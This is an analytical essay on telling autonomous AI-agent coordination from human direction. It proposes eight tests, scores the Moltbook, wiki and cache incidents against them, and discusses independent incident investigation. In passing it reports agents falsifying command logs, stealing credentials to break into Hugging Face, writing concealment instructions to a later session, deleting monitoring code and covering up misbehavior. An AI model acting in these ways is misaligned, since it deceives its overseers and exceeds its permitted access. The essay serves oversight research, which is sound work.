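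Anthropic chose the subject and paid for the computing. No agent had to decide whether the search was worth its share of the cost, so Olson's problem did not arise. The project is good evidence that hundreds of agents can contribute to one result, but almost no evidence that they would choose a common aim for themselves. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research on related systems at the University of Copenhagen, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

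Training agents to work in teams could make them more likely to team up when nobody has assigned them to. OpenAI believes its own teamwork training had this effect in July, and the same could happen at other companies as they train more agents for large teams. A developer could check for this at several points in training by giving agents separate tasks and no way to communicate, then counting how often they try to contact one another.

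## Observations that would tell agent coordination from human direction

When 950 agents produce one result, the result alone does not show whether they chose to work together or somebody told them to. Eight tests could help distinguish the two. No one has run any of them in full, but the records from 2026 already contain evidence relevant to some.

### Eight tests

#### Full records of operator prompts

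Researchers would draw a random sample of agents that took part in a joint activity and collect everything people had told them, including personality files, standing prompts, chat messages and the times of any edits. Reviewers who had not seen what the agents did would then mark which instructions asked for the activity. Most of the sample should have such instructions if people directed the activity, but many should have none if the agents organized themselves.

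Vague prompts are the main difficulty. An operator who wrote "be crazy" made a strike more likely without asking for one, so the coders need a category between "asked for" and "not asked for". Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts from July, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified a command or its output. These were all small trials, but a log that an agent can alter is poor evidence of what the agent did.

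#### Withdrawal of operators while agents keep running

A study could ask a randomly chosen half of its operators to stop messaging their agents and editing the agents' files for two weeks, but keep paying to run them. The other half would carry on as usual. Joint activity should fall among the agents left alone if people were directing it, but continue at about the same level in both halves if the agents were coordinating by themselves.

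Agents can keep following human direction while their operators are away, because an instruction such as an order to preach revolution stays in SOUL.md. Researchers would therefore have to check those files as well as watch what agents do in their operators' absence. Technical failures could cause the opposite error, making autonomous agents look human-directed. Moltbook's February shutdown was almost the reverse of a test with absent operators, because agents lost access and needed their operators to restore it. Li reports that 75.4% of the agents whose timing had at first looked autonomous later disappeared from the data, but their operators may not have bothered to reconnect them.

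#### Randomized seeding of topics

Researchers could write 40 harmless proposals for joint action, such as compiling a list of broken skills, and post 20 of them at random. Suppose agents then carry out nine of the posted proposals and two of the 20 unposted ones. Agents would probably have carried out about two of the posted proposals anyway, because they share a model or have read the same instructions, so posting accounts for about seven of the nine.

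If agent-only networks are an early warning of collective action, proposals posted there should lead to action, including by agents that heard of them only from other agents. If the networks are theater, the proposals should get replies and little else, unless operators take an interest. A test should therefore use dull proposals, because people would notice a new religion and might promote it through their agents. Even a clear result would show only that agents can carry on what a person started, not that they would have started it themselves.

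#### Contributions that cost the contributor

Each agent would have its own scored task and a fixed budget, and some would meet another agent that needed help. Helping would use up some of the agent's budget and bring it no benefit. Comparing the scores of agents that had the chance to help with those of agents that did not would show how much helping lowered the helpers' scores. If the early-warning reading is right, some agents will help unprompted despite the lower score. If the theater reading is right, they will write about solidarity but won't spend their budgets on helping.

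For help between agents to count as evidence of coordination, the helper has to give something up. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) measures how much help agents send compared with how much others request, and a figure above 100% means they also sent help nobody had asked for. But agents gave up nothing by helping in that experiment, so the figure measures willingness rather than sacrifice. Agents that seem generous could also just be obeying, as may have happened in July when agents accepted risky assignments from their peers. To check for this, researchers could have a peer ask some agents to spend the same amount on something useless, just as firmly as it asks others for help.

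#### Effects outside the platform

Before the agents start, researchers would choose something to count outside the network, such as purchases, changes to a shared program or logins to a company's servers. They would then compare agents that saw a call to act with similar agents that did not. Agents that coordinate should produce effects that require several of them. If the calls are only for show, the agents should do nothing outside the network beyond what their operators ordered.

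Records kept by an outsider are especially useful because the participants are less able to edit them. In its own analysis of the July attack, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But an outside effect still doesn't show who wanted it. For example, agents promoted a real messaging app on Moltbook that people had built.

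#### Repair after an obstacle

Researchers would delete a page the group relies on, or stop the agent that hands out work, at a random time and without warning the operators. They would record how long the group took to recover and who made the repair. Coordinating agents should notice the loss, agree on a replacement and tell the rest of the group. A group under a person's control should stay stuck until that person steps in.

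Fast recovery can mislead because an ordinary script can restore a page within seconds. Agents can also seem to be coordinating when each has found the same substitute separately. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers who found the wiki messages, told Fortune that the agents "tried a variety of venues", which they could have done together or separately. In July the agents' record was mixed. After Hugging Face revoked the credentials they had stolen, one agent posted on the board that the route no longer worked, and others decided to wait.

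#### Uptake by newcomers who never met the founders

In this experiment, researchers would replace the agents a few at a time until none of the originals remained. These newcomers could read everything the group had written, while a second set of newcomers would start with an empty record. Any practice that appears only in the first set was inherited, and the newcomers would probably have invented any practice that appears in both sets anyway.

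Whether later agents take up a custom is important evidence. After OpenAI erased the messages in its software store in early July, the next agents it launched were leaving messages again within a day of starting. On Moltbook, newcomers might also learn a custom from the site's own instructions. But if the custom depended on the people operating the founding agents, it should die out when they leave, or survive only as a phrase that agents repeat without following the custom.

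Simon suggests a simpler case for studying inheritance. OpenAI has documented an agent that wrote instructions into the summary it passed to its next session, including some to conceal information. The next session partly followed them. Researchers can see both the message and its effect, although the case involves only one agent.

#### Replacement of one model by a mix

Several groups of agents would face the same task with the same means of communication. Some groups would contain only copies of one model, while in others, models from different developers would replace a quarter or half of the copies. If copies cooperate because they think alike, cooperation should fall as the share of other models rises. If it doesn't fall, agents with many different owners could plausibly cooperate too, as would be expected under the early-warning reading.

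Agents that keep cooperating after their model is replaced could still be under human direction, because an operator's orders should work about as well on any capable model. Replacing the model is therefore a useful test only after researchers have used prompt records to rule out human direction. They would also have to test each model alone first, because a weaker replacement could lower the results without being any less cooperative.

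### How Moltbook and the two incidents score

In the table, "shown" means that the records contain the result expected if agents coordinated. "Not shown" means that researchers looked in records that could have contained it and did not find it. Everything else is "not measured". *Fig* (2026), which describes an automated system for drawing out group behavior in agents, uses a similar rule. Its scoring instructions leave a verdict blank when the evidence is insufficient, and an agent's own account is never sufficient. Ars Technica reported that agents called themselves a "swarm" in three of the wiki posts, but the table does not count that as evidence of coordination.

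| Test | Moltbook | Wiki incident | Cache incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator prompts** | Not measured: only a handful of operators described theirs | Not measured: the researchers had the posts but not the instructions | Shown: the original instructions did not ask agents to organize |
| **Operators withdrawn** | Not measured: the shutdown cut off the agents, not their operators | Not measured: outsiders do not know whether people intervened during the runs | Shown: agents organized for days with nobody directing them |
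| **Random seeding** | Not measured: no study posted calls to action at random | Not measured: there was no comparison group | Not measured: one agent's request started the main board, but nobody planted it at random |
| **Costly contributions** | Not measured: public data omit the agents' other work | Not measured: posts do not reveal what helping did to an agent's own task | Shown: agents ended their own runs to get information for others |
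| **Outside effects** | Not measured: public data cover only the site | Not measured: posts contain test answers, but not whether other agents used them | Shown: agents broke into Hugging Face, whose own records confirm it |
| **Repair** | Not shown: agents complained about spam, but studies report no case in which they stopped a spammer | Shown: agents made backup pages while the moderator was deleting others | Shown: an agent restored a teammate's missing file after inviting objections |
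| **Newcomers** | Not measured: "isnād" spread while an agent that had promoted it was still posting | Not measured: self-chosen names do not reveal who was new | Shown: a later group copied digital signatures from old messages |
| **Mix of models** | Not measured: public data do not name the models | Not measured: nobody has published which models took part | Not measured: about 95% of the agents ran on one model, and the rest on another from the same company |

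None of the entries marked "shown" comes from a controlled experiment. For instance, there was no comparison group with an empty board for the newcomers who copied signatures. The cache incident scores well partly because investigators could read the agents' transcripts. Moltbook's column contains one negative result and seven gaps, so it doesn't show that Moltbook's agents would have failed the tests.

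### How far one observation should change an opinion

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × *P*(observation if early warning) / *P*(observation if theater).

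To use illustrative figures, suppose someone puts the odds of the early-warning reading against the theater reading at 1 to 4, which gives the early-warning reading a probability of 20%. An agent then posts a manifesto. If this had a 90% chance of happening under the early-warning reading and an 80% chance under the theater reading, the odds are multiplied by 90/80, or 1.125. The probability of the early-warning reading rises only to about 22%.

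Suppose an agent gives up part of its own task to help others, though nobody told it to. If the chance of seeing this is 30% under the early-warning reading and 2% under the theater reading, the ratio is 15. The odds of the early-warning reading then rise from 1:4 to 15:4, a probability of 79%. The manifesto was more likely than this under both readings, but it hardly helps to choose between them.

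Doubt about the records quickly weakens such evidence. If investigators might have missed an operator's instruction, a contribution that appears unprompted could have a 10% chance under the theater reading instead of 2%. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, and the odds would be 3 to 4.

The same arithmetic applies when researchers find nothing. If a thorough search finds no costly contribution, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, which lowers the odds from 1:4 to about 1:5.6. If the researchers had no records that could have shown one, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. Most of Moltbook's entries in the table are of this second kind.

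Many weak observations add less evidence than they seem to, because agents that have read the same instructions and one another's posts are not independent. Ten manifestos would multiply the odds by about 3.2 if each were independent evidence, but with these agents the tenth adds almost nothing to the first.

This calculation treats the two readings as mutually exclusive, but both could be partly right. People may have directed most of the famous posts, and the site's agents may also have been capable of some coordination.

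### Whether 25% success would mark meaningful coordination

A threshold set in advance would be simpler than weighing each observation, and neither side could move it after seeing the results. In April, Ruan (2026) proposed in *Governance by Design* that a cooperative success rate above 25% would mark meaningful coordination. Moltbook's rate of 6.7% is well below that, which places its agents in what Ruan calls a proto-social phase. Ruan also notes that the rate doesn't track change over time.

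But the rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Moltbook's 6.7% is 11 successes in 164 threads. If a stricter definition of collaboration excluded 121 of the 153 failures, the rate would be 11 in 43, or 25.6%, which is above the threshold even though the agents' behavior would be the same.

Task difficulty matters just as much. A group that succeeds 30% of the time has gained nothing from cooperating if one agent with the same total budget succeeds 40% of the time. But even a 2% success rate may reflect very good coordination if no single agent can solve the problems.

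A success rate can also rise without cooperation. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) trained groups of three agents in a game where they had to reach an exit. In one set of final tests, exactly one agent got out in 25.85% of episodes, but only 1.07% of episodes contained any cooperative event, and the three agents never all got out in the same episode. Counting an episode as a success when one agent escaped would put this group above Ruan's threshold.

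Even an accurate cooperation rate does not show who directed the cooperation. For example, the operator of Moltbook's comment farm could have made four accounts succeed together every time.

Several measures are better than one. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tracks five, including total output, how evenly the work is spread and how often agents help when asked. High output with a very uneven spread might mean that two agents did everything. *Colosseum* (2026) judges agents by their actions as well as their messages. It uses tasks for which researchers can calculate the best possible joint result, such as dividing up jobs in a software team, and measures how far the agents' choices fall short of it. If a team scores 80 out of 100 while three of its members do better than they would under the best plan, those three may be colluding against the rest.

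A threshold could still be useful within one carefully defined test. For example, agents with no instruction to cooperate might have to outperform a single agent with the same total budget by 25 percentage points. That threshold would not apply to a different task.

### What investigators need

Outsiders cannot run most of these tests without help from the companies involved. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log serious incidents involving agents and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, deeper investigations of the worst ones.

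As The Decoder summarizes the proposal, investigators should first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether copies colluded and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause and check whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address it.

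METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behavior. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behavior changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

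The August investigation of the cache incident fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyze the records, but they couldn't run the research model behind most of the agents. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behavior. According to Simon, OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted that model. Unless the company restores it, nobody can repeat the July runs with an empty board or a different mix of agents.

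Rerunning a model can also help distinguish intent from confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough if the model was only trying to make a program faster, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around it. Similarly, an agent that writes to a shared folder may be contacting its peers or just saving its notes, and researchers could find out which by rerunning it with a folder that no other agent can read.

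Investigators need to know about uneventful runs too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect near-misses as well as accidents. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators can't turn that number into a rate without knowing how many similar agents had the same opportunity and did not take it.

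The records need protection. METR argued in October that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as critical to security, because the systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehavior. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

The evidence about Moltbook is scattered. Meta has the posts and private messages, operators have the personality files, and the companies that supply the models know which model each agent called. Operators would have to agree to share their files, and those who had scripted their agents most closely would be the most likely to refuse. A study should therefore report how many operators refused as well as what the others' files contained.

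### Results that would count against each reading

The view that these networks are an early warning of collective action by agents would lose support if prompt records from a random sample showed that people had asked for nearly all the striking joint behavior. It would lose more if capable agents with different owners worked on a hard common problem for a long time and repeatedly declined to help one another whenever helping meant giving something up. Failures by the models of January 2026 are much weaker evidence against it, because on this view the ability to coordinate will grow. Its supporters should say in advance which models ought to succeed and by when, because otherwise they can explain away every failure by pointing to the next generation of models.

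The theater reading would be hard to defend if, after their operators withdrew, agents kept up a demanding project, recruited newcomers and achieved something that an outsider's records confirmed. The cache incident came close, but its agents all worked for one company, so it is not a direct test of a public forum. Proponents of the theater reading also need to define human direction beforehand. If it includes the message that tells an agent to join, no result could count against their reading.
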